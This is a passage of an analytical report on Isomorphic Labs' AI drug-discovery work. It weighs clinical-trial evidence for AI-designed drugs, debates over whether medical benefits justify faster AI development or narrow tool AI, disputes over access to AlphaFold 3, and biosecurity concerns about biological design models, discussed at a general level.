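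The number of programmes has grown. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, counted 17 in May, in cancer, immunology and heart disease, and in November Hassabis spoke of more than 20. These counts are hard to interpret because a programme may have anything from a target and some early designs to a candidate nearly ready for trials, and the company has not published how many are at each stage.

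Jaderberg says, "Our hypothesis has been proven." That's fair if the hypothesis is that AI can help design molecules that do well in laboratory tests, though outsiders have not seen the data. The company has not yet begun to test whether these molecules will succeed in trials more often than other drugs, which is what matters to patients and investors.

### How other AI-designed drugs have fared

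Other companies have been testing AI-designed drugs in people for several years. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1, 21 (about 88%) had succeeded, well above the usual industry rate, which most estimates put between 40% and 65%. Of the ten that had completed Phase 2, four had succeeded, which is close to the usual rate for that phase.

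Neither number is very reliable. With only ten drugs, a Phase 2 success rate of 40% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The study also defined AI discovery broadly, including existing drugs for which AI had found a new use. Such drugs have often already passed safety tests, so they should do well in Phase 1 whether or not AI is good at designing molecules.

Even if the Phase 1 result is real, it improves a drug's overall chances less than it might seem to. A drug has to pass every stage, so its chance of approval is the product of its chances at each one. Suppose that 60% of drugs pass Phase 1, 35% of those pass Phase 2, 60% of those pass Phase 3, and regulators approve 95% of the remainder:

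0.60 × 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.12

These are round numbers, chosen to match the 12% approval rate. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 85% and changed nothing else, the total would rise to about 17%, and a company would need about six candidates for each approval instead of eight. Even a 100% Phase 1 rate would raise the total only to 20%. Raising the Phase 2 rate from 35% to 50% would increase the total by about as much as raising the Phase 1 rate from 60% to 85%.

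With this improvement, 85 out of 100 candidates would enter Phase 2 instead of 60, and about 55 would fail there instead of 39. Phase 2 trials are larger and more expensive than Phase 1 trials, so the cost of the extra failures would offset part of the gain. The calculation assumes that the additional drugs would do as well in Phase 2 as the others.

Phase 2 is the hard stage because it is usually the first proper test of whether acting on the target helps patients. Better design can't make up for a badly chosen target, but it can help somewhat. Some drugs fail because side effects force doctors to keep the dose too low to occupy enough of the target, and a more selective molecule could avoid that.

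Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target for its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. Rentosertib blocks an enzyme called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial, a small early version of Phase 2, Insilico gave 71 patients in China either rentosertib, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of lung function was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in patients on the placebo.

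The result is encouraging because lung function normally declines in this disease. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. A few patients could account for much of the difference between the groups, and only a larger, longer trial can establish whether the difference is real.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, has got further. In December 2025 Takeda reported that the drug had met its main goals in two Phase 3 trials, clearing patients' skin better than a placebo. It began at Nimbus Therapeutics, which worked with the software company Schrödinger. People disagree about whether to call it an AI-designed drug, because the two companies relied heavily on physics-based simulation, including the free-energy calculations against which Isomorphic compares IsoDDE's affinity predictions. Zasocitinib is good evidence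 that accurate affinity calculations can contribute to a successful medicine. But its target, an enzyme called TYK2, was already a safe choice. Another company's TYK2 drug won approval for psoriasis in 2022. The designers therefore had to make a better molecule for a proven target, which is the part of the problem where computation should help most.

No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by mid-November 2026, according to Dina. That is weak evidence against the technology, because drug trials usually take most of a decade and most AI-designed candidates entered them recently.

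Isomorphic's first trial probably won't show whether the drug works, because Phase 1 trials often use healthy volunteers. The company's cancer drugs could show signs of working earlier, since researchers usually test new cancer drugs in patients even in Phase 1 and can see whether the tumours shrink. For an immunology drug, the first real evidence that it works would normally come in Phase 2, at least a year or two after the first dose.

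## What the company shows in arguments about the benefits of AI

People often cite AlphaFold in arguments about how fast to build advanced AI, what kind to build and who should control it, and they have started to cite Isomorphic too. The two are different kinds of evidence, because AlphaFold 2 largely solved a scientific problem and anyone can use it, while Isomorphic is a private company with no drug in human trials. Most of the best-known arguments are about AlphaFold or AI in general, and not all of them apply to Isomorphic.

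### Whether cures justify building AI faster

Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more detailed case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He counts those years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks and can run as millions of copies. The essay is about AI in general and mentions AlphaFold as a breakthrough that has made biologists less sceptical.

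Many biologists still object that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs people or robots to carry them out. He thinks major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, which come about once a year, arguably drive more than half of progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill, and that many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

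CRISPR also supports the opposing argument, that earlier discovery does not shorten the development that follows. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program it to cut chosen stretches of DNA, and a regulator first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023. An earlier discovery would have led to an earlier approval, but it would not have shortened the eleven years between them.

Amodei accepts that cells, animals and trials limit the pace, though he expects AI to find ways around some of these limits. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly. A drug with a large effect needs less testing, as the COVID-19 vaccines showed. But the vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the virus. A drug that prevented Alzheimer's disease perfectly could still need years of testing, because people on the placebo would take years to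 become ill.

In November 2026 Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", in a clip that Reece (2026) quoted in *Disease relics*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted that his 2024 forecast had depended on powerful AI arriving first. The two statements are consistent if Amodei thinks powerful AI has nearly arrived, and the 2024 essay gave 2026 as the earliest date for it. There is reason for caution, though, because he was speaking in a video for investors in Anthropic's share offering, and in 2024 he had warned that AI companies praising the benefits of AI can sound like propagandists.

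According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review called this timetable impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing. As evidence, the magazine wrote that the technology industry had never created a successful drug company, and that even Isomorphic, with $5 billion of new money, had not yet started a trial.

A single drug could meet Amodei's timetable. With seven years of testing, one that enters trials by late 2029 could reach patients by late 2036. But that leaves only three years to find the right targets, design the molecules and finish the animal tests for four groups of diseases that include hundreds of separate conditions. Most of the candidates would then fail unless success rates rose a lot. Meeting the timetable for all these diseases would therefore require both much better candidates and much shorter trials.

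Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a long-running blog for *Science*, made a more specific objection in a 2022 column for *Chemistry World*. He argued that AlphaFold would not revolutionise drug discovery, since drugs mostly fail in trials because the target is wrong or the drug is toxic, and a protein's structure rarely helps with either. His point about choosing the target still holds, but Isomorphic has since gone well beyond AlphaFold 2 and may be able to help with toxicity. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, Jaderberg suggested using the company's models to predict how a drug would interact with the body's other proteins as well as its target.

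Drug companies describe gradual progress. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told MIT Technology Review that AI is "creeping into everything we are doing every day", including summarising thousands of safety reports. Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. That would be a large gain, but Boshoff says AI won't solve the problem "in a day". An Axios article by Primack and Rychlewski (2026) has a blunter headline, *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

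Even if AI speeds up cures, that doesn't settle how fast to build it. Suppose that building advanced AI a year sooner brought forward a cure for every cancer by a year. Cancer kills about 10 million people annually, so the extra speed would save up to 10 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would cause more deaths on average than it prevented if it also raised the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points (10 million divided by 8.2 billion). Counting other diseases would raise that threshold. It would fall if we included future generations, or if clinical trials limited how quickly cures arrived, because a year of faster AI would then bring cures forward by less than a year.

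Amodei does not argue for speed at any cost. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 as a companion to his earlier essay on benefits, set out the risks, and he followed it in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Hassabis has also expressed doubts about the pace, telling the *Guardian* in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold.

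### What Isomorphic asked Parliament to change

Isomorphic's own requests to the British government support part of the critics' case, because the company would have less reason to make them if better models were enough. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee examining personalised medicine and AI, it asked for better health data and clearer rules for drugs designed with AI.

The company wants the government to connect the National Health Service's genetic records, laboratory results, prescriptions and patient outcomes, and to add newer measurements, such as gene activity in single cells. It also wants Britain to join the European Union's planned system for sharing health data. Such data could help researchers choose better targets, addressing the weakness Lowe identified. But researchers would still lack enough data on how drugs behave in living animals. In the Sequoia interview,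 Jaderberg said that these data are scarce and that researchers can't generate much more of them. He hopes that miniature organs grown on chips will eventually provide a substitute.

The company also wants a national commission to decide how regulators should treat computer predictions, such as those of a drug's toxicity, when a drug developer applies to start a trial. It is reasonable to want guidance before the first applications arrive. But Isomorphic would benefit if regulators gave such predictions more weight, and nobody outside the company can currently check IsoDDE's predictions. Regulators would need to test the models on drugs with known effects.

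Faster administration would save less time than shorter trials or fewer failures could. According to the company's evidence, a commercial trial in Britain takes an average of 122 days to set up, already below the government's target of 150. If the government could cut that to zero for three successive trials, a drug would reach patients about a year sooner.

### Whether narrow tools are enough

Some people draw the opposite lesson from AlphaFold and argue that society can have the medical benefits of AI without building superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets out a version of this view in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He proposes limits on computing power and strict legal liability for systems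 that combine all three, with lighter rules for those that don't. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, wrote *The Hopium Wars* (2024) in reply to Amodei's essay. He argues that tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, could provide most of the benefits Amodei hopes for.

AlphaFold fits this description well. It predicts protein structures better than any person, but it can't do anything else and does nothing until someone gives it a molecule. However, it does not show that tools of this kind can produce medicines, and Aguirre and Tegmark are not writing about Isomorphic's drug programmes.

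The company's experience so far is mixed evidence on whether narrow AI tools are enough for drug design. Jaderberg told Sequoia that drug design would need "half a dozen AlphaFolds", each solving a different problem, such as whether the body absorbs a drug or whether the liver breaks it down. These would still be narrow tools. But no predictor could check every possible molecule, so Isomorphic also wants agents, AI systems that choose their own next steps, to search for promising designs.

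An agent that only searches for molecules is still fairly narrow. Jaderberg compares the task to the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion with a move that experts first took for a mistake. He said that Isomorphic's chemists had doubted some of the designs its generative models proposed, and that laboratory tests had then proved the models right. If so, a system can outperform experts at design without being able to do much else, which supports Aguirre and Tegmark. The company has not published the cases, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

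In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs described agents that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems", which sounds broader than searching for molecules. Working out what causes a disease means weighing conflicting papers and messy patient data, the kind of work that general language models do. Isomorphic has not said what its agents are built on. If they depend on the most capable general models, the company's success would be weak evidence that society can do without such models.

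Developers of general models are also entering the field directly. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own drug discovery programmes, some of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, argues that smaller specialist companies have little time to show that they offer something the AI laboratories can't build or buy. Isomorphic is better placed than most of them because of its money and its links to Google DeepMind. But no one has yet shown that either specialist or general models produce better medicines, so the competition doesn't settle the argument about tool AI.

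Hassabis wants both general AI and specialised systems. He sees general AI as the ultimate tool for science because it could come up with new hypotheses, while a system like AlphaFold can only solve the problem it was built for. He also expects general systems to use specialised ones, much as a biologist uses AlphaFold now. On that view, narrow tools remain useful but leave the hardest part of science to people. Aguirre and Tegmark could accept this and still think that keeping control justifies slower progress.

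### Who can use the models

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without its code, although DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2. Researchers could use AlphaFold 3 through a free website, the AlphaFold Server, but only for non-commercial work and at first for only ten predictions a day. The server offered only a short list of common ligands, so a chemist could not use it to test a new drug.

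A group of scientists wrote an open letter to *Nature*, and hundreds of others signed it. They argued that nobody could properly check or build on the results without the code, and that the journal had ignored its own policy on sharing it. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code and not received it. *Nature* replied that its editors can make exceptions, and that private companies do much important research that might otherwise stay unpublished.

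The dispute was about Isomorphic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. A few days after publication, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November. The licence let researchers run and modify the code for non-commercial purposes, but academics had to apply for the trained weights, the numbers that make the model work. The terms also banned anyone from using the model's predictions to train a competing one.

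These terms protected Isomorphic only briefly. The paper described the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and by the end of 2024 companies could use the first Boltz model for free. That is probably the best commercial argument for keeping IsoDDE's methods secret. A patent can protect a drug, but it is much harder to stop rivals from using a published idea for training a model. Drug companies would have less reason to pay Isomorphic if they could run an equally good system themselves, and investors would have less reason to fund the next system.

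Jaderberg told *Nature* that the company had no plans to reveal how IsoDDE works, but hoped its report would "galvanize" other teams. It could, since knowing that a result is possible encourages people to look for it. In the article, which *Scientific American* reprinted, Corso, of the Boltz team, called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass". For AlQuraishi, the problem was that "we know nothing of the details."

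Secrecy harms mainly those researchers whose work has little commercial value, such as those studying diseases of poor countries. They can use AlphaFold 2 and, under its licence, AlphaFold 3, but not IsoDDE. AlphaFold's millions of users are therefore evidence for the benefits of open scientific tools, not of Isomorphic's current approach. The company's benefits will have to come through its medicines, and will depend on what they cost and who can get them.

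Another question is what the public should get in return for its data. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that researchers, many of them publicly funded, had shared freely. Isomorphic also uses UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health and genetic data, and is now asking for better access to patients' records. The British government has a financial interest in the company through its Sovereign AI Fund. It could also require a more direct return for access to health data, such as free use of IsoDDE for academic research.

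### Misuse

The tool AI argument is mainly about losing control of AI, but people can still misuse a tool that they fully control. A model that helps chemists understand how molecules affect the body could, in principle, help someone design a harmful molecule. Google DeepMind said it consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry about the risks before releasing AlphaFold 3. This was a sensible precaution, but DeepMind chose the experts and made the final decision.

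In a 2023 paper, biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two kinds of risk. General language models could help people with little training do things that previously needed an expert. Biological design models are harder to use, but could increase the harm a skilled person can cause. AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE are closer to the second kind. Using both kinds of model together may be more worrying than using either alone, because a general agent could run the specialised model for someone who doesn't know how. In Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, Amodei also names misuse as a serious risk alongside faster drug design.

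Experts disagree about how dangerous design models are. In 2024 more than a hundred protein designers signed a statement saying that the benefits of their field far outweighed the current risks, and promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that existing models could not design a new virus from scratch, largely because the data they would need did not exist. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University started from a known virus and used AI to design working viruses that infect only bacteria. That is still a long way from a threat to people, but it suggests that such assessments go out of date quickly.

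Screening also needs regular updates. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders had missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing, and the improved software caught most but not all of them.

Keeping IsoDDE private makes it harder to misuse, but also prevents outside experts from assessing what it could do. DNA screening works whichever model someone has used, but it doesn't cover small molecules, which chemists make without DNA and which are the focus of most of Isomorphic's known partnerships. Governments rely instead on controls over dangerous chemicals and their ingredients.
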